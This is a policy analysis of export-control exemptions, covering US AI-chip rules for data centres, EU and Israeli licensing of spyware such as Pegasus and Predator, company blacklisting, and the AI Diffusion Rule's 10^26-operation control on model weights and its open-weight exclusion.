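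A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting chips abroad to recommend products to shoppers. But the same chips could also train a language model, so the exclusion depends on how the customer uses them each day. The data-centre operator would have to know how they are used, and a customer that wanted to cheat would have a reason to hide it. The exclusion applies only to the data-centre control, so it does not help a data centre in Brazil that needs a licence to get the chips.

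### Early reactions

Singapore's government answered that the country was a trusted business hub and that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. According to Ang, the government was also discussing the details with US officials. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was "prepared" and would examine data centres more closely, because it did not want to become a transit point for chips bound for China. Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. Before the Bureau announced the rule, Malaysia had already begun checking whether companies had re-exported chips.

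Brazil's place on the list was harder to understand, since the Megaspeed allegations concern Southeast Asia. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticised the Bureau for never explaining it. According to the newsletter, the most likely reason was a project under construction in the port of Pecém, where TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, had planned a data centre.

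John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step in keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands". EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the data-centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was interim. It is already in force, but the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

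### Who can change a list, and can a country earn its place?

| List | Who changes it, and how | Reasons given | Stated standard for countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Groups A:5 and A:6 | The Bureau, by a rule that can take effect at once | Detailed for the Emirates | No fixed standard; alliance and export controls both count |
| License Exception IEC | The Bureau, by editing a web page | A country's controls match or they don't | Yes, for each item |
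| AUKUS arms exemption | The State Department, after certifying the partner to Congress | Comparable export controls | Yes, but only for the two countries Congress chose |
| Japan's favoured countries | The cabinet, after public comment | Weak controls and lost trust, in South Korea's case | In part; South Korea stayed off after fixing its law |
| US licence requirement for AI chips | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting one other official | Diversion risk | No published threshold in the rule's summary |

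The Bureau did not have to consult the public before issuing either of its 2026 rules. The Emirates' new status took effect the day the Bureau released the text, four days before official publication. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department relied on a 2018 law to issue the November rule without prior notice and comment. Acting quickly is easier to defend for a restriction, because advance notice would let smugglers stock up. There seems to be less reason to upgrade the Emirates without waiting for comments, particularly from people who might have asked about hacking tools.

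A change may originate with someone other than the official who signs it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Companies and foreign governments that want to change the rule may therefore need to persuade people outside the Commerce Department.

None of the five lists has a stated human rights test for countries, so officials may never consider how a favoured country's police treat people, either when the country joins the list or when an exporter ships to those police.

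A government can work towards a stated standard. Australia changed its law to qualify for the AUKUS exemption, and a country that wants to qualify under IEC can see which controls it lacks. Thailand has promised closer checks on data centres, but the United States has published no figure for how much diversion it will tolerate, so Thailand could reduce smuggling and still not know whether it has done enough to get off the chip list.

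## Do exemptions lead to abuse, and what do exporters say for them?

Authorities do not review exempt exports beforehand, so when a repressive government is found to have European or Israeli spyware, it is natural to suspect that an exemption allowed the sale. Exporters reply that most of their sales are harmless and that licensing delays these as well as the dangerous ones.

Neither point shows whether exemptions lead to abuse. To judge that, we need to know what permission, if any, the sellers had in the cases investigators have documented. In most of the recent cases, a government had either granted a licence or required one by law.

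### The case against the EU's controls

The most detailed criticism of the EU system is *Looking the Other Way*, which the campaign group Human Rights Watch published in May 2026. The group's researchers sent freedom of information requests to licensing authorities in all 27 member states, asking for the figures on cyber-surveillance items that each state had already given the Commission for its annual report.

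Seven states sent documents: Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden. Eight authorities, two of them Belgian regions, said they had reported no such exports. By the group's count, the other 12 requests failed. France never answered, and Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain refused. These five are among the EU's largest exporters of surveillance tools. The Netherlands also refused, though its ministry had published a version of the same figures online.

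The Commission turned down a request for the full set. It argued that the data were confidential, that they concerned decisions still in progress, and that member states had sent them through an encrypted system. The last reason is weak, because encrypting a file in transit has no bearing on whether the public may read it. When the Netherlands and Slovenia asked how to handle the group's appeals, the Commission supplied text for a refusal, and both copied it almost word for word.

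The figures the researchers received rarely link a product to a country, so the researchers had to infer some of the links. Poland received applications for only one type of item in 2023, telecoms interception systems, and refused none. Rwanda was one of the destinations, so Poland must have licensed interception systems for export there. The Polish ministry confirmed that it had issued a licence. Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017, but the ministry said that several agencies had examined the risk of human rights violations and found none.

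Bulgaria licensed exports of hacking tools, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, according to its own figures. Security researchers had already documented Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists. The Bulgarian minister claimed "zero tolerance for abuses" and declined to discuss Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy.

The May report describes both cases as exports, but the data record only permission to export, and a company can get a licence and then lose the deal. A June follow-up, Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria licensed surveillance exports to rights violators* (2026), is more careful about this and has better evidence. It relies on licensing records from 2018 to 2023 for one company, Circles, which sells equipment for locating phones and intercepting calls. The records cover 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates.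 Human Rights Watch checked the files' metadata and matched their export codes with codes that the ministry had released separately. It does not know whether Circles shipped anything, and the company did not reply to its questions.

In 2019 the UN rapporteur David Kaye called for a moratorium on export licences for surveillance technology, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights later supported the call. Governments would grant no licences until either the tools could be technically restricted to lawful uses or governments ensured that the tools went only to countries where an independent court authorises their use. The Committee to Protect Journalists criticised Israel's decision to relax its marketing rules for cyber products.

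A literal freeze on licences would not stop exports that don't need a licence, such as phone interception systems sent to Canada under the EU's general authorisation EU001. Governments would also have to suspend the exemptions to stop those exports.

### Why the public can't match products with countries

EU countries' reports on surveillance exports don't show which products were approved for which destinations. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in January 2024, each country fills in four spreadsheets, which cover applications by type of product, applications by destination, the total approved, and the total refused with its value in euros. Suppose a country receives two applications in a year, one to send an interception system to Chile and one to send spyware to Azerbaijan, and it approves one and refuses the other. A reader of the spreadsheets can tell that someone applied to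 export spyware and that someone applied to export to Azerbaijan, but not whether the government allowed spyware to go there.

Human Rights Watch argues that reporting separate totals defeats the purpose of the 2021 regulation, which requires the annual report to cover products, issuing states, destinations and decisions. The regulation lists all four in one sentence but doesn't say that a single table must connect them. Still, members of the European Parliament who negotiated it said they wanted outsiders to be able to monitor exports, which is hard to do with separate totals.

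The Commission told Human Rights Watch that it separated the figures because only a few companies exported these items when it wrote the guidelines, so a combined table might identify them. Human Rights Watch replies that the tables contain no company names. This does not fully answer the Commission, because EU statistics law also protects companies that a reader could identify indirectly. When a country has only a handful of exporters, an informed reader could often guess which ones the figures describe.

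The Commission also worries that combined figures could undercut governments that refuse sales. If Germany blocked a sale to a foreign interior ministry and the refusal became public, sellers in other countries would learn that the ministry wanted to buy. This concern is fair for recent refusals but weaker for older ones. The Commission published its 2022 figures in January 2025, and a ministry that wanted spyware in 2022 had probably bought some by then.

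When asked about Bulgaria, the Commission replied that member states "are solely responsible for licensing decisions on dual-use exports". The Record reported that the Commission also pointed to its dialogue with industry, academics and civil society, which it uses to balance security and trade.

Human Rights Watch wants governments to publish the exporter, end user, destination, value and outcome of every licence application, with the reason for the decision. It mainly objects to licences that governments granted, and does not recommend that the EU narrow its general authorisations.

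### The case for exemptions

The exporters' simplest argument for exemptions is that licensing takes too long. An Israeli marketing licence took 120 days on average in 2017, and a police force with money to spend this year may not wait that long, particularly if it also has to wait for the export licence.

Delay is fairly easy to measure, because an authority knows when it received an application and when it decided. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024*, for example, includes statistics on licensing performance. It also describes expediting applications as another way to save time. Britain did this for exports to Ukraine in 2024, so exporters got quicker answers and officials could still refuse.

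Exporters also say that strict rules make them lose sales to less scrupulous rivals. Lost sales are much harder to measure than delay. A company that loses a contract while waiting for a licence has a reason to blame the licence, even if the customer preferred a cheaper product. Estimating the loss would require comparing similar bids with and without a licence requirement, but the buyers are mostly intelligence services that don't explain their choices.

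Some evidence suggests that companies respond to stricter enforcement. In November 2022 Natasa Pilides, Cyprus's commerce minister, told visiting members of the European Parliament that 30 surveillance businesses had operated there in 2020 and nine remained. According to the European Parliament's *Mission report following the visit to Nicosia and Athens* (2022), she attributed the fall partly to better enforcement. Circles had been based in Cyprus before it moved to Bulgaria. Intellexa, which sells the spyware Predator, started in Cyprus and later set up in Greece.

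The reasons for these two moves are uncertain. Cypriot police had investigated a surveillance van belonging to Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, so export rules may not have been the main reason. But if strict enforcement did drive the companies out, they went to other EU countries, where the same regulation applies. That would support making the other authorities equally strict at least as well as it would support exporters who argued that one strict authority achieves little by itself.

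The rival-supplier argument also has a moral version, which holds that if an abusive police force will get spyware anyway, refusing a licence costs the exporter money without protecting anyone. This may be true of products with many sellers, but it is less convincing for tools that only a few companies can make, and the same reasoning would justify selling almost any weapon to almost anyone.

The best argument for exemptions is that they free officials for difficult cases. Officials who are legally required to review every case may have little time for each one, as happened with wiretapping in Greece. The intelligence service needed a prosecutor's approval for each wiretap, and until recently a single prosecutor handled about 60 requests a day, which allows eight minutes for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. An export authority that must examine every shipment of lasers and solvents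 could face the same problem.

This argument works better for dual-use goods in general than for surveillance tools. In 2024, EU governments granted more than 18,000 individual licences for other dual-use items but received only 320 applications for cyber-surveillance items. Exempting low-risk lasers would save officials a great deal of work and give them more time to examine those 320 applications. Exempting surveillance tools for friendly countries saves comparatively little work, unless a very large trade takes place under EU001 that these figures don't show. It also removes from review the cases where the extra time would be most useful.

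### What permission did the sellers have?

The European Parliament's *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023) presents the findings of a committee of inquiry that spent about a year investigating Pegasus and similar spyware. NSO Group told the committee that it had sold Pegasus in at least 14 EU countries and had ended its contracts with two of them. Many people assume these were Poland and Hungary, but neither NSO nor Israel has confirmed it.

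The Polish purchase is unusually well documented. A former head of the state audit office produced two invoices showing that Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau had bought spyware through a Warsaw company called Matic. The bureau paid 25 million zlotys from a fund for victims of crime, which Polish law did not allow. The inquiry concluded that the authorities had used Pegasus illegally against people they regarded as political opponents.

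Poland bought Pegasus in 2017. Israeli law required an export licence for the sale, and NSO probably needed a marketing licence as well, because the exemption from marketing licences did not cover most cyber products until about 2018. As the law was written, Israeli officials would therefore have had two opportunities to stop the sale. Israel has not published either licence, and the inquiry complained that neither vendors nor licensing countries would discuss their customers.

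Israeli licensing officials may not have felt free to block the sale of Pegasus to Poland. The spyware reached Poland after meetings between the two countries' prime ministers. If the leaders discussed it there, as some reports allege, an official would have found it hard to object. The buyer was also an anti-corruption agency, which a review is likely to approve because spyware is supposed to be used to fight serious crime.

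The committee established more about the licences for Predator. The Greek government disclosed in December 2022 that it had given Intellexa two export licences on 15 November 2021. One covered a sale to Madagascar, despite that country's poor human rights record. In April 2023 a Greek minister confirmed that the government had also licensed the export of Predator to Sudan, but the committee could not establish whether Intellexa held that licence.

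The fate of the Sudanese order is much less certain. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, Haaretz and Inside Story used flight records to link Dilian to a private jet that flew between Greece, Cyprus and Sudan in 2022. They reported that it secretly delivered surveillance technology to the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia. The inquiry report presents this as an established illegal export through Larnaca airport in Cyprus. According to Insurance Journal (2023), however, Sophie in 't Veld, the member of the European Parliament who drafted the report, told reporters that the lawmakers suspected the route through Cyprus but could not prove it because the authorities would not cooperate.

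In 't Veld was firmer about the licence itself. Export Compliance Daily (2023) quotes her as saying that "there is evidence" that Greece licensed spyware for Sudan. The shipment could have been diversion, an approved export or smuggling, and none of these would be an abuse of an exemption. If the licence named a Sudanese state agency and the jet delivered the equipment to the militia, the equipment was diverted from the recipient that officials had approved. If the licence named the militia, officials approved the delivery. If the cargo had nothing to do with the licence, it was smuggled.

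Cyprus's role is also disputed. The minister told the delegation that neither Intellexa nor companies connected with members of NSO's board had a Cypriot licence, but the committee called the country a major export hub. *Spyware*, the European Parliament's press summary, urges Greece and Cyprus to repeal any licences that conflict with EU law. A company can be based in one EU country, get its licence in another and ship from a third, so products could have left Cyprus without a Cypriot licence.

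Predator's best-known targets were in Greece itself. The phone of the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis was infected for about two months in 2021, and someone tried to infect the opposition politician Nikos Androulakis's phone that September. The Greek data protection authority later traced some 300 text messages connected with Predator to about 100 devices. The government denies buying or using it. Whoever the buyer was, an EU supplier would not have needed an export licence, because most dual-use items can move freely inside the Union. Export controls would therefore have done little to protect Koukakis, even without exemptions.

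In some earlier cases, no export control applied. In 2012 and 2013 researchers linked FinFisher, made by Gamma International, to governments including those of Egypt, Bahrain and Turkmenistan, though Gamma denied that the samples were its product. The sales came before the 2013 Wassenaar entries, which is probably why any of them escaped review.

The recent case that looks most like an exemption involves the Swedish company MSAB, which sells devices that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents. According to trade data, it has exported them to India every year since 2023. The Swedish authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the controls because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. An officer using one usually has the phone in hand, so the owner tends to know about it. Indian authorities are suspected of having hacked journalists and activists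 since at least 2019, but Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that anyone had misused MSAB's products there.

| Case | Permission | What nobody has established |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus to Poland, 2017 | Israeli law required an export licence and probably a marketing licence | What Israeli officials knew and considered |
| Predator to Madagascar | Greek licence, November 2021 | How much the officials checked |
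| Predator to Sudan | Greek licence | Who held it, and who received the product |
| Circles equipment to Azerbaijan and 14 other countries | Bulgarian licences, valid for one year each | Whether the company shipped anything |
| Interception systems to Rwanda, 2023 | Polish licence | The seller, the product and the agency that wanted it |
| Predator used in Greece | None needed if the supplier was in the EU | Who operated it |
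| MSAB devices to India | Apparently none needed | Whether anyone misused them |

The table leaves out some important sales whose legal basis is unclear. *Spyware*, a later release from the European Parliament, reports that the French company Nexa Technologies sold Predator to Egypt, Vietnam and Madagascar. The Cypriot company Passitora sold a surveillance vehicle to Bangladesh in 2021, and Bangladeshi staff reportedly trained on it in Greece. Either seller may have had a licence, or may have sold without one it needed.

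### What this means for exemptions and for licences

The documented cases don't show that exemptions are the main way abusive governments get spyware. If the EU abolished every general authorisation, the extra licence applications would go to the same authorities that approved sales to Rwanda and Madagascar.

The law gives those authorities a lot of freedom. EU rules on arms exports require governments to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the item for internal repression. The dual-use regulation refers to those rules but only requires officials to consider such risks, so an official can consider Azerbaijan's record and still approve the sale. A duty to refuse would probably have made more difference in the Bulgarian cases than any change to the exemptions.

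The evidence does not show that exemptions are safe. Human Rights Watch asked for licensing data, which leaves out exports that needed no licence, and the Commission's figures also leave them out. If police in one of the ten EU001 countries used a European interception system on reporters, the reporters would be unlikely to learn which company had made it. The lack of such cases may mean that the ten countries behave well, or that nobody has been able to look.

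Licences also leave a useful record when officials approve a sale they should have refused. The Madagascar licence is dated and signed, so once it became public, journalists could name the official who had authorised it, Ioannis Smyrlis. He then resigned to take a post in the governing party. That was a mild consequence, but under a general authorisation there would have been no official to name. The Circles records, too, exist only because Bulgaria required applications.

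So an exemption for surveillance tools does harm mainly by removing evidence, because a careless authority would have approved most of the exports anyway. If the authority is careful, the exemption also removes a real chance that it would have refused them.

### Did Israel's list pick the right countries?

Israel's 2021 list of 37 countries approved to buy cyber products is a rough test of whether officials can tell safe customers from unsafe ones. The list left out Poland and Hungary, where the European Parliament's inquiry found that governments had used Pegasus against critics. It included Greece, Spain and India.

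Spain, India and Greece, all on the Israeli ministry's list of most trusted customers, had spyware scandals either before or after the list was drawn up. In Spain, investigators found Pegasus on the phones of Catalan politicians. The allegations in India were about two years old when the ministry drew up the list. Including Greece was a more forgivable mistake, because the Predator cases there became public only in 2022, but Koukakis's phone was infected in the summer of 2021, a few months before Israeli officials put Greece on the list.

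The list did not cause the Greek cases, since Predator came from Intellexa and not from an exporter in Israel. But the cases show why it is hard to predict abuse from a country's reputation, as officials did, without seeing what people there are doing in secret. The misjudgment might have mattered, because NSO had offered Greece a 50 million euro deal in January 2020, though the two sides eventually dropped it.

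Kaye proposed asking whether an independent court must authorise surveillance, which an official can at least look up. Greece would probably have failed this test, because its intelligence service needed approval only from a prosecutor who worked inside the service. But spyware was illegal in Greece in 2021, so whoever used Predator was ignoring the legal procedure altogether, and a better procedure might not have stopped them.

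An individual review could in principle catch what a country list misses, such as a buyer that pays through an intermediary with money from a fund for crime victims. Israel's review did not catch this in Poland's case, perhaps because it came too early, and the officials may never have seen the source of the money. They could have investigated afterwards, but Israel has been reluctant to help with investigations. A Spanish court provisionally closed its Pegasus case because the Israeli authorities did not cooperate.

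### Blacklisting a company

A government that has lost confidence in a company can override an exemption by putting the company on a restricted list. In November 2021 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added two Israeli spyware companies, NSO and Candiru, to its Entity List. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that both face a "presumption of denial". An American company must apply for a licence to supply them with anything covered by the US dual-use regulations, and it should expect a refusal.

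Excluding NSO by name is the reverse of a named-party exemption. Private security companies in Israel can normally receive hacking tools under the US License Exception ACE, but NSO, an Israeli company, cannot receive the same tools. The Bureau can exclude it without downgrading Israel or rewriting the exception, so other Israeli companies can still receive the tools.

But the listing only makes it harder for NSO to get American servers, software and know-how. Israel still decides whether NSO may sell Pegasus to a particular police force. The listing also does not bind other suppliers. The Bulgarian records include licences for exports to NSO and its parent group in Israel, although Human Rights Watch does not say whether Bulgaria issued any of them after November 2021.

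Blacklisting also comes late. The Bureau acted about four years after Poland bought Pegasus and four months after an international group of journalists published evidence that it was widely misused. Dilian's case took longer. The United States imposed sanctions on him in 2024, and an Athens court convicted him in February 2026 over the surveillance of journalists, politicians and others. He has said he will appeal.

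The Bureau added NSO and Candiru to the list in 2021 but may have removed them by December 2026. Because it can add and remove companies, an exporter has to check the current list before each sale.

Some American lawmakers still see the entity list as useful. In September 2026, according to Techdirt's *entity list* page, they asked the commerce secretary to add Appin, an Indian company that Reuters had described as a leading cyberespionage firm. Appin is a hack-for-hire business, which customers pay to break into someone's accounts and bring back what it finds. It can do this without exporting spyware, so a licence requirement for hacking tools might never apply to its sales. Adding Appin to the list could still cut off some of the American technology it relies on.

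## What exemptions did the first US control on model weights contain?

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the first US control on model weights on 15 January 2025, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also added an entry, 4E091, to the control list. The entry covered the weights of any unpublished, or "closed", model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. Sending those weights to any country required a licence. The Bureau never enforced the rule, so its exemptions can only be judged from the text.

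According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau described its aim as a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries. It singled out weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. A model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to work out, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. One theft could be enough for the weights to spread, because the thief can copy the file and send it anywhere.

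### What 10^26 operations means

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The rule includes a worked example for a simple network with N parameters, the numbers it learns during training. For each piece of training data, the network performs about 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how its parameters should change. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

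By this formula, a language model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion words or parts of words. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take nearly 8,000 years to perform that many, and 24,000 such chips would take about four months.

Exporters had to count the operations used for fine-tuning and other later training, but not those used to collect and prepare data. The Bureau also tried to stop laboratories from avoiding the threshold by training a huge model, using it to write training material for a smaller one, and exporting only the smaller one. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished material from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that material. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations used to train that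 model as well.

The Bureau used training compute as a stand-in for capability because, for a given design, models trained with more operations tend to perform better. Compute is also convenient for a regulator because developers of the most advanced models set a compute budget before training starts, so they know early whether a model will exceed the threshold. The Bureau called compute a "reasonable proxy" and promised to consider better measures if they became available.

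The US set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about that many operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

The control also covered some weights that had never been in the United States. If a company abroad trained a model on advanced chips subject to US export rules, the Bureau treated the chips as a major component of the "plant" that had produced the weights, which made the weights subject to US rules too. A French laboratory that used Nvidia chips could therefore have needed US permission to send its own model to Brazil, even if it had later fine-tuned the model on uncontrolled chips.

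### Published weights

The broadest exemption was a scope exclusion, under which entry 4E091 did not control weights that were "published" as the US dual-use regulations define the term, however much compute was used to train them. The Bureau of Industry and Security generally does not control published information, but it also gave reasons specific to AI. It said that open weights let small research groups study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products that the big laboratories lack the expertise for, such as translation software. It also said that governments and independent researchers can examine an open model for risks without asking its developer.

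The Bureau judged these benefits outweighed the risks "for now". It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it believed the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

The exclusion also covered private models made by training a published model further, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the original training operations, whichever was higher. For example, if a published model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a company could have used another 4 × 10^25 to adapt it for drug research. The extra training would be above the fixed limit but only 20 per cent of the original, so the company could have exported the adapted model without a licence.

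The drafting was careless here. The Bureau's introduction to the rule gave the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, but the entry, which has legal force, set it at 2.5 × 10^25. The entry also measured the 25 per cent against operations "defined in Note 2", but it had two notes labelled Note 2.

### Closed models behind the best open one

The entry also excluded some closed models, which the Bureau described in its introduction as less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download.

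The legal test, however, compared the two models only indirectly. An exporter had to identify the most advanced published model, as ranked by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and then work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was outside the control.

Suppose the answer was 3 × 10^26 operations. The entry would have applied to closed models as follows.

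| Training operations of the closed model | Better than the best open model? | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | Yes | No, because it is below 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No, because it is below 3 × 10^26 |
| 4 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The rule gives the wrong result for the second and third models if the aim is to control whatever is more capable than the best open model. The second is more worrying because the Bureau itself believed that closed developers had secret methods that got more capability out of the same compute. A laboratory with such methods could have built a model that was more capable than the best open model and still exempt.

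An exporter could classify its own model using guidance from the Bureau, or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they published any. Otherwise it could ask the Bureau for a ruling. To give companies some certainty, the Bureau specified that the threshold number of operations should not fall when someone found a more efficient way to train, so such a discovery would not make an exempt model controlled.

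### License Exception AIA

For closed models that remained under control, the Bureau created a general authorisation called License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The company receiving the weights, or its ultimate parent, had to be headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners. Ten of these were in the EU: Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain and Italy. The others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

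The Bureau chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied interests. A qualifying company could receive weights even in countries that were not on the list, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau allowed this because American developers might need to keep copies of their models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

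Exporting weights to a company based anywhere else required a licence. The Bureau would review applications with a presumption of denial because, it explained, even one diversion could do extreme harm. It also expressly excluded weights from License Exception STA, which lets exporters send many sensitive items to allies.

Under AIA, the weights also had to be in a facility that met three sets of security requirements, which the Bureau had written for large data centres.

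One set of requirements covered the building and its computer systems. The operator had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The rooms with the main servers could not have windows. The site needed guards patrolling around the clock, or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

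Another set of requirements covered the weights, which had to be on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a two-terabyte file, that rate is only about 127 kilobytes a second, so this requirement would have applied to many ordinary connections.

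The last set covered staff. The operator had to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems and run a programme to detect insider threats. It was not supposed to give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for private companies based there needed extra vetting.

Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet these conditions, eight months after the deadline for most of the rule. On that timetable, a laboratory could have sent weights abroad under AIA in the summer of 2025, before the receiving data centre was secure.

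### Foreign employees and cloud customers

Giving a foreign researcher in California access to a model's weights counts as a "deemed export", so a worldwide licence requirement could have stopped laboratories from using many of their own staff. The Bureau waived the requirement for permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country. The waiver allowed a Chinese engineer with a permanent job at an American laboratory to work with the weights, but it did not cover a visiting academic from Brazil.

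The waiver did not override the conditions for data centres abroad. If the same engineer had once worked for a Chinese ministry, the laboratory could have let her handle the weights at its California office but should not have let her walk unescorted through its data centre in Norway.

The Bureau did not explain the waiver. American laboratories hire many people from abroad, and losing them would presumably have damaged the technological lead the rule was meant to protect. But an employee can copy a file, so the waiver relied on the laboratories' own security. The detailed conditions in the AIA exception applied to exports made under it, not to a laboratory's offices in the United States.

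The American subsidiary of an Indian company might rent chips in Texas from a cloud company to train a controlled model. The cloud company would not be exporting the finished weights by handing them over in Texas, but the subsidiary might then send them to its parent in India. The Bureau told cloud companies to treat such a customer as a warning sign and ask whether it planned to export the model. If so, the cloud company should apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one.

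### Three transfers under the rule

An American laboratory that wanted to copy a controlled model to its own data centre in Japan could have used AIA if the data centre met the security conditions, since the laboratory would have met the headquarters test and Japan is not under an arms embargo. It would not have had to notify the Bureau first, because AIA's requirements for advance certification and reporting applied to chips, not weights. The outside assessor's yearly certificate would have been available to the Bureau, but it concerned the building's security and did not have to show which models were inside.

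The same laboratory wants to copy the model to an Emirati company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, where the company is its partner. AIA would not have covered this, however secure the data centre was, because the recipient is not based in the United States or a listed country. The laboratory would have had to apply for a licence, which would probably have been refused.

The laboratory could have changed the arrangement instead. If an American cloud company had run the Emirati data centre and received the weights, AIA could have applied, since the Emirates were not under an arms embargo. It is less clear whether AIA would have applied if the laboratory had kept ownership of the weights and run its own servers in a building rented from the Emirati company. The text seems to allow this, because AIA depended on who obtained the weights and how secure the building was, not on who owned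 it. An enforcement official might still have asked whether the landlord's staff could reach the servers.

The simplest solution would have been to leave the weights in Japan and let Emirati customers use the model over the internet. The Bureau imposed no new restrictions on hosted access. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, it had long left such access uncontrolled if the foreign user could not download the software or obtain its code.

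The third transfer is a developer posting its weights online. This would have needed no licence or security measures, and recipients would not have had to be in a partner country, even if the model had been trained with 10^27 operations. A Chinese military laboratory could have downloaded the file the same day. The Bureau added a sentence to its data-centre requirements saying that they did not prevent "intentional publication" of weights. But the developer would have needed a licence to send the weights privately to a tester in the Emirates before posting them, because they were not yet public. Security researchers had a similar problem with unpublished flaws before 2017.

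Publishing a model's weights could also have exempted other companies' models. If the new open model was the best available, every closed model trained with less compute than was needed to match it would have become exempt. This applied no matter who published the open model, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American export control by releasing a good enough one.

### Objections and the drafters' answers

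Many complaints were about how the rule ranked countries. Its list of partners left out India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 EU members, including Poland. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies. According to O'Melveny, another law firm, the Bureau later cited industry concerns that the restrictions were suppressing innovation, limiting access to markets and hampering diplomacy with countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.

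The drafters justified the short list by arguing that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the recipient has been vetted and the country is an ally with strong export controls. They also gave each unlisted country a chip quota, which could double if its government gave security assurances, and let individual data-centre operators apply for larger amounts.

The control on weights had no comparable provision. Assurances from the Polish government could have brought more chips to Poland, but they would not have changed the presumption against sending controlled weights to a Polish company. The drafters intended such a company to rely on hosted access instead. That is reasonable for a business that wants to use a model, but less reasonable for one that needs to run it on its own machines because its data is confidential.

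A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, which can happen in two ways. Open models may catch up, so that the control covers weights no more capable than those already public. The rule addressed this by letting the threshold rise with the best open model. Training methods also improve, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations may become as dangerous as an older one that took 10^26. The rule had no automatic adjustment for this. The Bureau would have had to notice the change and write a new rule, and although it promised to consider better measures, it did not commit to a date.

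The treatment of open weights is harder to defend. The Bureau justified a worldwide licence requirement by arguing that once weights were diverted, their spread would be difficult to stop. A developer that publishes its weights causes that spread deliberately. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also says that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if applied only at the right chokepoints.

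The Bureau justified the exclusion on the grounds that open models were still too weak to warrant a control, and said the government would keep monitoring them and consider action if the risks grew. The exclusion therefore depended on open models remaining less capable than closed ones. If they caught up, the Bureau would have had to either control publication, which it had traditionally left uncontrolled, or accept that the control on closed weights no longer protected much. The rule did not specify how capable an open model would have to be before the government acted.

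### Repeal without enforcement

Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) report that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and that the department planned to issue a formal notice and a replacement.

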